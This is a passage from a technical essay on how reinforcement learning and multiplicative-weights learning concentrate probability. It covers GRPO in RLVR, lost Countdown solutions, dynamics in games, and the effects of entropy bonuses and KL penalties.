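The dependence on batch size fits the theory of drift, but the simulation isn't a clean test of it, because neither of the appendix's two update rules for GRPO, as written, is neutral Wright–Fisher drift. The first gives every correct answer a fixed score of 1, so the batch has no influence and nothing can drift. The second samples groups and subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes no update when a whole group is correct. It also works on logits, which lets the leading answer gain while wrong answers remain.

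Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four symmetric regions that all give the maximum reward. Most of the probability ended up in one region, even though they had added an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Since the rewards were equal, the cause must have been the starting policy, the way the network represents the grid, or chance, but the result doesn't distinguish between these.

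### How chance can fix a worse option

So far chance has only chosen among equals, but it can also override a difference in reward. A rule that the economist John Cross proposed in the 1970s gives a simple example. Draw one option, observe its reward r, and move the policy towards that option's corner by a fraction η × r of the distance. The drawn option's share becomes

p + ηr(1 − p),

and every other share is multiplied by 1 − ηr. Averaging over the draws, option i changes by η p_i(r_i − V), which is the replicator equation's step. Börgers and Sarin (1997) established this connection in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*. Over a fixed period, a learner that takes small enough steps stays close to the replicator path.

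The long run can be different. Suppose we leave out D, combine A and B into one option with reward 1 and a starting share of 0.4, and give C a reward of 0.8 and a starting share of 0.6. At η = 1, a single draw of the better option gives it all the probability, so C can win only if the learner draws it every time. Each draw of C makes the next more likely, so its chances on successive draws are 0.60, 0.92, 0.984, 0.997 and so on. The product of all these chances is 0.54, so the worse option wins more often than not.

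C wins about one time in seven at η = 0.1 and less than one time in a million at η = 0.01. A small learning rate makes this failure unlikely, but no fixed learning rate reduces its chance to zero.

Whether the learner ever tries another option depends on how quickly the chance of drawing one shrinks during an unbroken run of a single option. Under Cross's rule, that chance shrinks exponentially, so its sum over all future steps is finite and the learner may never try the alternative again. If the chance shrank only like 1/t, the sum would be infinite and the learner would eventually try something else.

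Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general result in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. They showed that a learner with only its own samples faces a trade-off. It can be certain to converge to the best option, but no faster than 1/t, or it can converge faster with a positive probability of settling on the wrong option. The ranking of methods under exact updates can therefore reverse under sampling. The natural gradient can settle on the wrong option because it converges exponentially fast, while the plain gradient converges slowly enough to keep sampling the alternatives.

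### Correct answers that the batch misses

In RLVR, an update can also lower the probability of a correct answer because that answer happened not to appear in the batch. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect with an objective that combines expected advantage and a KL penalty of weight β towards a reference policy. The paper groups the answers to a question into modes, each of which is one way of solving it or getting it wrong.

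With exact calculation, the best policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with advantage/β as the exponent. All correct modes have the same advantage, so they grow by the same factor, and none loses probability. With a batch of G answers, the exponent for mode i becomes

N_i × advantage/(βG),

where N_i is the number of times the mode appears. A mode that doesn't appear has an exponent of zero, so its probability is simply divided by the normalising constant. If that constant is above 1, every mode missing from the batch loses probability, whether it is correct or not. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each correct mode in the batch was more likely, under the reference policy, than every wrong mode in the batch. In other words, the suppression begins once the model is already confident on the question.

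Suppose a common correct method has a probability of 0.60, a rare correct method 0.10 and a single wrong mode 0.30. A batch of eight answers will miss the rare method 43% of the time. Suppose one such batch contains six answers by the common method and two wrong ones. With β = 1 and GRPO's usual scaling of advantages, the common method rises to 0.76 and the rare one falls to 0.082. The exact calculation would have raised the rare method to 0.136.

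Batch size is only part of the explanation. If the rare method replaces one of the six common answers in the batch, its probability still falls, to 0.092. Even an infinitely large batch would lower it to 0.090 under the same formula, because N_i/G approaches the mode's own probability as the batch grows. The exponent therefore approaches p_i × advantage/β instead of advantage/β. The same extra factor p_i makes the plain softmax gradient favour the larger of two tied options. The paper's finite-batch effect thus combines sampling noise with a preference for common answers that more samples would not remove.

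Shared parameters can spread the effect to other questions. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on only one class, Persian, and measured its accuracy on a related held-out class, Siamese. Accuracy on Siamese declined, and did so faster when the model's representations of the two classes were more strongly coupled. Larger groups also sped up the decline, so taking more samples per update does not necessarily preserve alternatives.

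### Lost solutions in the Countdown task

For most mathematics problems, nobody can list every correct solution, so it is hard to tell how many training has eliminated. The Countdown task avoids this difficulty because a program can find all the solutions. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and a solution must use every number once, with ordinary arithmetic, to reach the target.

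Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the task to study two training runs on 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one with GRPO and one with the older algorithm PPO. They sampled 320 answers per problem, using 150 test problems for the PPO run and 135 for the GRPO run. Coverage is the fraction of all distinct solutions that appear among those samples.

| Run and training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
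|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Coverage first rose in the PPO run, largely because the untrained model had rarely produced answers in a valid format. It then fell by two-thirds between steps 50 and 275, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%. (The paper describes this rise as "more than fiftyfold", but by its figures it was less than sixfold.) Coverage also fell, from 0.564 to 0.286, on 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, so harder problems becoming unsolvable can't explain the whole loss.

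Zhou and Li then asked whether the model could no longer complete the missing solutions or just no longer started them. They grouped solutions by their "entrance", the first number and operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the entrance "4 ×" can lead to 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or to 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

Zhou and Li measured how much PPO training lowered the model's log-probability of valid solutions written by the solver. The drop was concentrated at the start of the solutions, at 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation and 0.28 nats per token afterwards. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71.

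They also wrote the entrance for the model and let it continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model completed a solution from a chosen entrance at a rate of 0.018 without this help and 0.212 with it. Some of that increase is automatic, since an unaided model must first choose the right entrance. But 0.212 is about three times the 0.070 that the paper calculates for picking a path at random after the entrance. It is also higher than the 0.113 measured at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it now seldom started them.

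Zhou and Li found 28 entrances that appeared at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied these entrances, the later model completed 53% of its attempts and the earlier one 48%, a difference within the margin of error. In the simplex picture, these options had shares that were too small to show up in the samples but had not reached zero. The model could still complete them because its answers share arithmetic skills, whereas an option with its own separate logit would not improve through training on the others.

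The Countdown results show a large loss of correct solutions, but they don't prove that ties caused it. Complete correct solutions tie because they all earn 1. Entrances generally don't tie, because the reward of an entrance is the chance that the model will finish correctly from it, and that chance varies. If the model finishes correctly more often from one entrance than another, ordinary concentration will favour the better entrance. Zhou and Li's explanation combines reward gaps and limited sampling. An entrance that does badly early on loses probability, and the model then samples it too rarely to learn that it has improved.

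Reusing the early model recovered some of the lost coverage. On 100 test problems, blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 with their values from step 50 raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Taking half of the samples from the step-50 model raised coverage further, to 0.211, but reduced pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.161. Prompting the model to use a different method had little effect.

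Zhou and Li found a similar narrowing on ordinary mathematics problems. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RLVR reduced the entropy of the first calculation in each answer from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. On one word problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, though it still solved the problem.

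The size of the loss depended on the earlier training. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model that went through supervised training and DPO before RLVR, ended with a first-calculation entropy of 1.14 nats, only slightly below the 1.19 it had after supervised training. Over the same stages, its pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613. In the Countdown task, supervised training on several solutions per problem gave a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, while the final GRPO model had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. The supervised model had the advantage of seeing alternative solutions found by a solver, whereas the GRPO model could learn only from solutions it sampled itself.

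## Games: rewards that depend on what others do

In a game, an option's reward depends on what the other players do, so the best option can change as they learn. The replicator equation keeps its form, but r_i is now option i's average reward against the opponents' current policies. Some results for fixed rewards still hold, but others don't. For example, mean reward can now decrease.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 1. Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs and a fraction x of them cooperate. Cooperating then earns 1 + 2x and defecting earns 2 + 2x. Defecting always earns 1 more, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of 2.72 per unit of time. Mean reward is 2 + x, so it falls as probability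 concentrates on defecting, even though defecting is the better option for each player. If 99% of the population cooperates at the start, mean reward falls from 2.99 to just above 2 by time 10, and everyone ends up worse off.

### Dominated options die out

Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means it earns more whatever the other player does. Under the replicator equation, strictly dominated options always disappear. Akin (1980) proved this for a single population, and Samuelson and Zhang (1992) extended it to games between two populations.

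When one option dominates another, the proof needs only the ratio of their shares. If option j strictly dominates option i, then

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j ≤ −δ,

where δ is the smallest advantage that j ever has over i. It is positive because the opponents have finitely many combinations of options. The ratio p_i/p_j therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−δt). Since p_j can't exceed 1, p_i goes to zero. This is the ratio law again, with the smallest possible gap in place of a fixed one.

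The process can repeat. An option that did well only against dominated options may become dominated once those options are gone, and then die out too.

A mixture can also dominate an option that no single option dominates. Suppose an opponent alternates between Left and Right. Option X earns 1 against Left and 0 against Right, Y earns the reverse, and Z always earns 0.45. An even mixture of X and Y always earns 0.5, so it strictly dominates Z. In continuous time, Z's probability tends to zero because ln p_Z falls steadily relative to the average of ln p_X and ln p_Y.

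In discrete time, the outcome depends on the form of the update. At a learning rate of 1, two rounds of multiplicative weights multiply the weights of X and Y by 2.72 and the weight of Z by 2.46, so Z's probability still goes to zero. The version that multiplies weights by 1 + η r_i gives factors of 2 for X and Y and 2.10 for Z, so Z ends up with all the probability even though it is dominated.

This happens because long-run growth under this version depends on the average of ln(1 + η r_i), which is lower for a variable reward than for a steady one with the same mean. In the example, this effect outweighs Z's lower reward once the learning rate exceeds 0.49. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) found this exception in a version of rock–paper–scissors with a fourth option, where the population's cycles make the rewards vary. The exception doesn't apply to an option that a single other option dominates,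 because its weight grows by a smaller factor than the other option's in every round.

### Strict equilibria and mixed equilibria

Many games have no dominated options, so where play ends depends on the game's equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change policy. The equilibrium is strict if any player who did so would be worse off. A player who mixes between options in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so a strict equilibrium is pure, with each player using a single option.

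Consider two players who each choose X or Y. Both earn 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y and 0 if their choices differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second player choose X. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

The game has two strict pure equilibria, X with X and Y with Y, and a mixed equilibrium at x = y = 1/3. If both players start slightly above 1/3, each makes X more attractive to the other, and both end up choosing X. If both start slightly below, they end up choosing Y. Only starting points on a single curve lead to the mixed equilibrium.

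Probability therefore concentrates, but not necessarily on the best outcome. If the starting values of x and y are drawn uniformly at random, about 26% of starts lead to Y with Y, where both players earn half as much as they could.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that mixed equilibria are not asymptotically stable under a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes the replicator equation. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts close to it stays close and converges to it. The paper shows that only strict equilibria can have this property. Earlier work had shown that all strict equilibria have it, so under these rules an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict.

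The argument for the replicator equation describes each player's policy by the log-ratios of its shares. Each log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference between two rewards, which depend on the other players' policies but not on the player's own. As a result, a set of starting points may move, stretch and bend in these coordinates, but its volume never changes.

If a mixed equilibrium attracted everything near it, a small cloud of points around it would have to shrink to a single point, which is impossible because its volume stays constant. A pure equilibrium can attract nearby points because its log-ratios are infinite, so a cloud can move towards it forever without losing volume. If only some players mix, or they mix over only some of their options, the same argument applies to the smaller game containing only the options in use.

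Learning might also settle into a cycle or another set of policies instead of a single point. Flokas and colleagues show that, for rules such as the replicator equation, any asymptotically stable set must include at least one pure outcome.

### Coordination games and genetic diversity

Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, applied a similar idea to biology. They modelled organisms with two genes and one copy of each (haploid organisms). Each gene is a player, and its variants, called alleles, are its options. The pair of alleles determines the organism's fitness, which both genes receive as their reward. The genes are therefore playing a coordination game, in which all players always receive the same reward. In each generation, the model multiplies an allele's share by its average fitness divided by the population's mean fitness.

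Earlier work had found that random games of this kind can have exponentially many mixed equilibria, which suggested that populations might stay diverse. Some games have infinitely many, as in this example from the paper:

| Fitness | Second gene: allele 1 | Second gene: allele 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First gene: allele 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First gene: allele 2 | 4 | 1 |
| First gene: allele 3 | 2 | 3 |

When the second gene's alleles are equally common, all three alleles of the first gene have an average fitness of 2.5. The population is then in equilibrium if the first gene's alleles have shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.25, 0.75) or any mixture of the two.

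Mehta and colleagues proved that if no row or column contains the same value twice, every starting population outside a set of measure zero converges to a pure equilibrium rather than to one of these mixed equilibria. In the example, one of the two allele pairs with a fitness of 4 survives. The condition excludes ties, which could let several alleles survive.

They conclude that natural selection works against genetic diversity in haploid organisms, and that preserving diversity requires other mechanisms, such as mutation and the formation of new species. Biologists already widely believed this, but no one seems to have formally proved it before.

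The proof covers only two genes in haploids, which carry one copy of each gene, and only weak selection, under which the alleles of different genes combine almost independently. In organisms with two copies of each gene, selection can preserve two alleles if carriers of both are the fittest. The proof also assumes that the population is effectively infinite, so there is no drift, and that the fitness of each pair of alleles is fixed, however common the pair becomes. If fitness can vary with how common a pair is, selection alone can maintain diversity even in haploids.

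### Hawk–dove in one population and in two

In the hawk–dove game, animals compete for a prize, and only hawks fight for it. The prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so its average reward is −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize and earns 2, while the dove earns 0. Two doves share the prize and earn 1 each.

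In a single population with a fraction h of hawks, hawks earn 2 − 3h and doves earn 1 − h on average. The replicator equation is

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

Hawks do worse as they spread because they meet each other more often. They gain share while they are a minority and lose it while they are a majority, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves from any mixed start. Mean reward is 1 − 2h², where h is the share of hawks, which gives 0.5 at the equilibrium. A population with 10% hawks would earn 0.98, but selection moves it away from that mixture.

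Biologists call a policy evolutionarily stable if it earns more against any nearby mixture than that mixture earns against itself. Here the half-hawk policy has an advantage of 2(½ − h)², which is positive for every other mixture. By the rule from the section on the replicator equation, the half-hawk policy's KL divergence from the current population falls at exactly this rate. The same argument shows that every evolutionarily stable policy attracts nearby populations in continuous time (Avramopoulos, 2016, *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*).

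His own proof concerns discrete steps and requires step sizes chosen to avoid overshooting like that in the traffic example. In hawk–dove, multiplicative weights brings the share of hawks to one half if the learning rate is below 4. At a learning rate of 5, the share overshoots and ends up alternating between about 0.15 and 0.85.

The outcome is different if two separate populations play the same game and members of each meet only members of the other. Let x and y be their shares of hawks. Then

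dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Half hawks in both populations is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If the first population starts with 51% hawks and the second with 49%, hawks get slightly more reward than doves in the first population and slightly less in the second, so the difference between the populations grows. By time 11 the first population has 99% hawks and the second has 99% doves. In general, the population that starts with more hawks ends with only hawks.

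In a single population, the spread of hawks directly lowers a hawk's reward. With two populations, a hawk never meets a hawk from its own side, so its reward depends only on the other population, as the volume argument requires. Flokas and colleagues write, in summarising earlier results, that even the weakest form of mixing can't be stable in an evolutionary sense. This holds for separate populations but not for a single one, as hawk–dove shows.

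### Cycling in zero-sum games

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. The first player's log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 4y − 2, and the second player's change at the rate 2 − 4x. The only equilibrium is x = y = ½.

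Suppose play starts at x = 0.80 and y = 0.50. The second player wants the coins to differ, so they shift towards tails. Once the second player is more likely to show tails than heads, the first player also shifts towards tails. When the first player is mostly showing tails, the second moves back towards heads, and the first follows. Both return to their starting policies at about time 7.0 and repeat the cycle forever. Each player's entropy rises and falls, but neither player settles on one option.

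The path can't spiral inwards because the players' combined KL divergence from equilibrium never changes. Write x* and y* for the equilibrium policies and u(x, y) for the first player's average reward. By the rule used for hawk–dove, the divergence of x* from x falls at the rate u(x*, y) − u(x, y). For the second player, whose rewards have the opposite sign, the corresponding rate is u(x, y) − u(x, y*). The total therefore falls at the rate

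u(x*, y) − u(x, y*).

If the equilibrium gives every option some probability, x* makes the second player indifferent between all options, and y* does the same for the first player. Both terms then equal the value of the game, so the rate is zero.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) used this conserved quantity to prove that, in two-player zero-sum games with such an equilibrium, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The conserved quantity keeps the log-ratios bounded, and learning preserves volume in those coordinates, so Poincaré's recurrence theorem guarantees the returns. With more than two options, the path may be far more complicated than a closed loop.

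*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) describes the learning dynamics using the mathematics physicists use for systems that conserve energy, with the total distance from equilibrium as the energy. The cycling also occurs in networks where each player plays zero-sum games against several others.

If no equilibrium uses every option, concentration and cycling can occur in the same game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that options absent from every equilibrium die out, and they describe play as wandering forever among the rest. They add that play can converge only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium, but this overlooks ties. If one player has two identical best options and the other has a single best reply, the identical options keep their starting ratio and play converges to a mixture.

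### Why discrete steps spiral outwards

When rewards are fixed, multiplicative weights follows the replicator path exactly, but in Matching Pennies it doesn't. Suppose both players use a learning rate of 0.5 and start again from x = 0.80 and y = 0.50. In the first round, heads and tails earn the first player the same amount on average, so x doesn't change. The second player loses 0.6 on average by showing heads and gains 0.6 by showing tails. The update multiplies the second player's weights on heads and tails by 0.741 and 1.350, so y falls to 0.354.

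In continuous time, the first player would start reacting as soon as y fell below one half. With discrete steps, x stays at 0.80 for the whole round, so play moves in a straight line instead of following the curved continuous-time path. It ends further from the equilibrium, and the total KL divergence rises from 0.223 to 0.268.

| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Total KL divergence |
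|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.354 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.231 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.122 | 0.425 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| 13 | 0.558 | 0.971 | 1.102 |
| 18 | 0.987 | 0.558 | 1.485 |

After one lap, the first player shows heads with probability 0.987 instead of 0.800, and later laps are wider. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the divergence never falls in games whose equilibrium uses every option, so play moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary of the simplex. They extended the result to different and decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that multiplicative weights with any constant step size leads to the boundary in games where the replicator equation keeps returning close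 to its starting point, although some researchers had expected the two to behave alike.

The probabilities move to the boundary but do not fixate on one option. Each player spends long periods almost certain to show heads, then long periods almost certain to show tails. After 1,000 rounds of the example, the probability of the less likely side falls to about 10⁻¹⁹ at its lowest. It recovers only because the update uses the rewards of both options, including the one the player almost never chooses. A learner that received only the rewards of its own choices would effectively never try the other side again.

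Policies still spiral away from the equilibria when players draw their options at random. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) shows this for players with fixed learning rates who then learn what every option would have earned against the opponents' actual choices.

A small change to the rule can make play converge. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) studied an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which replaces the latest reward r(t) with 2r(t) − r(t − 1). This treats the latest change in reward as a forecast of the next one, so each player starts to react before the opponent has finished moving. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, at a learning rate of 0.5, the ordinary rule increases the distance from equilibrium by about 12% per round, while the optimistic rule eventually shrinks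 it by nearly 30% per round. The instability of mixed equilibria therefore depends on the learning rule. Legacci and colleagues note, however, that the optimistic version converges when players observe their payoffs perfectly but diverges when they don't.

### Current policies and time averages

When players use multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game, the time average of each player's policies (the mean of all those used so far) converges to equilibrium. Textbooks often say simply that multiplicative weights converges, but the policy in use at any moment may be nowhere near equilibrium.

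In the continuous version of Matching Pennies, play circles the equilibrium, but its average over each lap equals the equilibrium. The second player's log-odds change at the rate 2 − 4x and return to their starting value after each lap. The average of 2 − 4x over a lap is therefore zero, so the average of x is exactly ½.

With discrete steps, the average policies can approach equilibrium even while the current policies move away from it. Over the first 18 rounds in the table, the average probabilities of heads are 0.494 for the first player and 0.581 for the second. After 1,000 rounds, both are within about 0.02 of one half. The averages have nearly maximal entropy, although the policies in use are almost deterministic most of the time. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that, for gradient descent with fixed steps in games with two options per player, total regret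 grows more slowly than the number of rounds even though play diverges from equilibrium.

If both players in any two-player zero-sum game use their average policies, neither can gain more by deviating than the sum of the two players' average regrets per round. The average policies therefore approach equilibrium as those regrets approach zero. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states this bound with the larger of the two regrets instead of their sum, which can understate the possible gain by a factor of two. Poker programs rely on this convergence of averages, as Piliouras and colleagues point out.

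Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the long-run record of joint choices approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over combinations of choices in which no player would earn more on average by always using one fixed option. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that simple learning rules can't be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, because finding one is computationally hard even for a centralised algorithm.

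A coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of dominated options. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Each option also has a copy that works the same way but always earns its user 0.1 less. If both players use the copy of A in odd rounds and the copy of B in even rounds, each earns 0.9 per round. A player who always chose the original A instead would match only half the time and earn 0.5 per round on average. Both players therefore have negative regret, although a strictly better option was available in every round. Players using multiplicative weights would not keep playing this way, because each copy's share shrinks exponentially relative to its original's.

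## Entropy bonuses, reference penalties and mutation

When rewards are fixed, selection alone shrinks the share of a worse option towards zero. An entropy bonus, a penalty for leaving a reference policy, or mutation can stop the decline. Each pushes the option's share up, and the push gets stronger as the option becomes rarer, so the share settles where the push balances the reward gap. How much probability the worse option keeps depends on how fast the push grows.

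### The entropy bonus

Suppose the objective is V + εH, which is mean reward plus ε times the entropy. Raising option i's share now adds r_i − ε ln p_i to the objective, apart from a constant, so a rare option has extra value. Under the natural gradient, the replicator equation becomes

dp_i/dt = p_i [r_i − V − ε (ln p_i + H)].

V and H are the same for every option and cancel when we compare two of them:

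d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j − ε ln(p_i/p_j).

An entropy bonus with weight ε stops the log-ratio between a better option i and a worse option j from growing forever. The log-ratio levels off at (r_i − r_j)/ε, so the shares settle in proportion to exp(r_i/ε).

The starting shares don't appear in this formula. In the four-option example, B starts three times as likely as A. With ε = 0.1, this ratio falls to 1.5 by time 10 and to 1.05 by time 31. The policy converges to 0.468 each for A and B, 0.063 for C and 0.00002 for D. A smaller ε leaves less probability on C and takes longer to equalise A and B, because log-ratios approach their limits at the rate ε.

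A bonus on complete answers equalises the probabilities of tied answers, so a strategy with more wordings gets a larger total share. In the earlier example of two strategies with 2 and 100 wordings, the first strategy would get only about 2% of the probability if all the answers were correct.

### The reference penalty

Write q_i for option i's share under the reference policy. If the objective is V − β KL(p, q), the same calculation gives

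d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j − β [ln(p_i/p_j) − ln(q_i/q_j)].

The reference penalty pulls each log-ratio towards its value under the reference, whereas the entropy bonus pulls it towards zero. The equilibrium shares are proportional to q_i exp(r_i/β). In the example, with the starting policy as reference and β = 0.1, they are 0.208, 0.623, 0.169 and 0.00009. B is still three times as likely as A, and C keeps more probability than under the entropy bonus because its probability under the reference is relatively high.

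These resting shares are the exponential tilt at τ = 1/β. An unpenalised learner using multiplicative weights passes through exactly this policy at τ = 10 and then continues towards the best set. If the penalised learner starts from the reference, it even follows the same path. At time t it has reached the tilt at

τ = (1 − exp(−βt))/β.

With β = 0.1, the penalised run reaches τ = 5 at time 6.9 and τ = 9.5 at time 30, and it never passes 10. A penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping early, except that stopping early takes fewer steps, while the penalty makes it safe to keep training.

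The equivalence holds only for exact natural-gradient updates. The plain softmax gradient has the same fixed point when the objective includes the penalty, but without the penalty its path never passes through that point, because B's lead over A grows from the start.

The reference must also stay fixed for the penalty to limit the total distance the policy moves. If the reference moves with the policy, the penalty limits only the size of each step. In a post on alternatives to policy gradients, Xu, Lu and colleagues use the previous policy as the reference at each step, so the optimum for each step is one multiplicative-weights update with a learning rate of 1/β. At β = 0.1, C's share is 0.169 after the first update, 0.027 after the second and 0.004 after the third.

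A training objective can include both forces. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum, which is proportional to

q_i^(β/(β+ε)) × exp(r_i/(β+ε)).

The entropy bonus flattens the reference distribution, and both weights reduce the effect of reward. With both weights set to 0.05 in the example, B ends up 1.73 times as likely as A. A and B are equally likely under the bonus alone, and B is 3 times as likely as A under the penalty alone.

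### What the two forces cost

| Weight | Shares with entropy bonus (A, B, C, D) | Mean reward | Shares with KL penalty (A, B, C, D) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314, 0.314, 0.257, 0.115 | 0.833 | 0.079, 0.238, 0.390, 0.292 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 0.356, 0.356, 0.239, 0.048 | 0.904 | 0.107, 0.320, 0.429, 0.144 | 0.770 |
| 0.1 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063, 0.00002 | 0.987 | 0.208, 0.623, 0.169, 0.00009 | 0.966 |
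| 0.05 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009, 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 | 0.243, 0.730, 0.027, 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.995 |

At a weight of 0.1, the entropy bonus lowers the mean reward by 0.013 from its maximum of 1, and the reference penalty lowers it by 0.034. The penalty has the larger effect here because the reference puts half its probability on the worst option.

Simple bounds cover the general case. The KL-penalised optimum must score at least as well as the policy that keeps only the best set in its reference proportions. That policy has a KL divergence of ln(1/P) from the reference, where P is the best set's share under the reference, so

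r* − V ≤ β ln(1/P).

The same argument for the entropy bonus, with n options of which m are best, gives

r* − V ≤ ε ln(n/m).

The reward lost to the bonus thus depends on how many options exist, while the reward lost to the penalty depends on how likely the reference makes the good ones. The difference matters when options are long sequences. There are about 10⁶⁰² sequences of 1,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Suppose one earns 1 and the rest earn 0. With a bonus of weight ε = 0.1, the best sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as any other, but there are so many others that its probability is only about 10⁻⁵⁹⁸. Its probability exceeds one half only if ε is below about 0.0007. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 instead, and a reference that gives the best sequence a probability of 0.01, its probability would be above 0.99.

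### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

A KL penalty can keep every option's probability above zero and still leave some options too rare to matter. At β = 0.1, D appears about once in 10,000 draws, and at β = 0.05, about once in 200 million. Researchers often add the penalty in the belief that it preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, for example, correctly proves that every option keeps some probability, and concludes from this that the model it trains "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

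Many training runs use much weaker penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer exp(100) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same weight gives the same ratio.

A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily produce more variety. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a policy over 100 options, with a high-reward region on each side. The regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1, but the reference made options in the lower-reward region almost seven times as likely. The two resting shares are equal at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. As predicted, the policy preferred the lower-reward region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.10. For these two regions, β mainly determines which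 one dominates, and only values near 0.132 keep them balanced.

If two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers do here, they keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. In another simulation, one correct region started 15 times as likely as the other and was still 15 times as likely after training. Sinha and colleagues write that a KL penalty merely opposes collapse and needs careful tuning. Under the formula, however, no tuning can make a rare correct answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

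But "collapse", in the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, is too strong a word for this case. The optimum is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference was, so it concentrates on one of them only if the reference already did.

Their experiment with a language model produced a more severe loss of entropy. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

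The formula can't fully explain this result. The optimum never favours the answer that the base model preferred less, but some runs apparently settled on 2, probably because training didn't reach the optimum. The penalty pulls the log-ratio of two tied answers back only at the rate β, so a weak penalty may be too slow to counteract random drift. An answer that no longer appears in the samples produces no corrective signal.

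*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves a theorem about penalties on strategies with a fixed weight β. If the highest-reward strategy's lead over the next, divided by β, is large enough, the optimum gives that strategy nearly all the probability. The theorem covers KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. In the four-option example, if A and B count as one strategy, a KL weight below about 0.04 leaves C and D with less than 1% of the probability between them. The paper also reports that GRPO runs with either penalty eventually lost accuracy abruptly. Its heading "Why divergences fail" is stronger than the theorem supports, because for a given reward gap, a stronger penalty keeps probability on other strategies, though it lowers mean reward.

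### The forward direction

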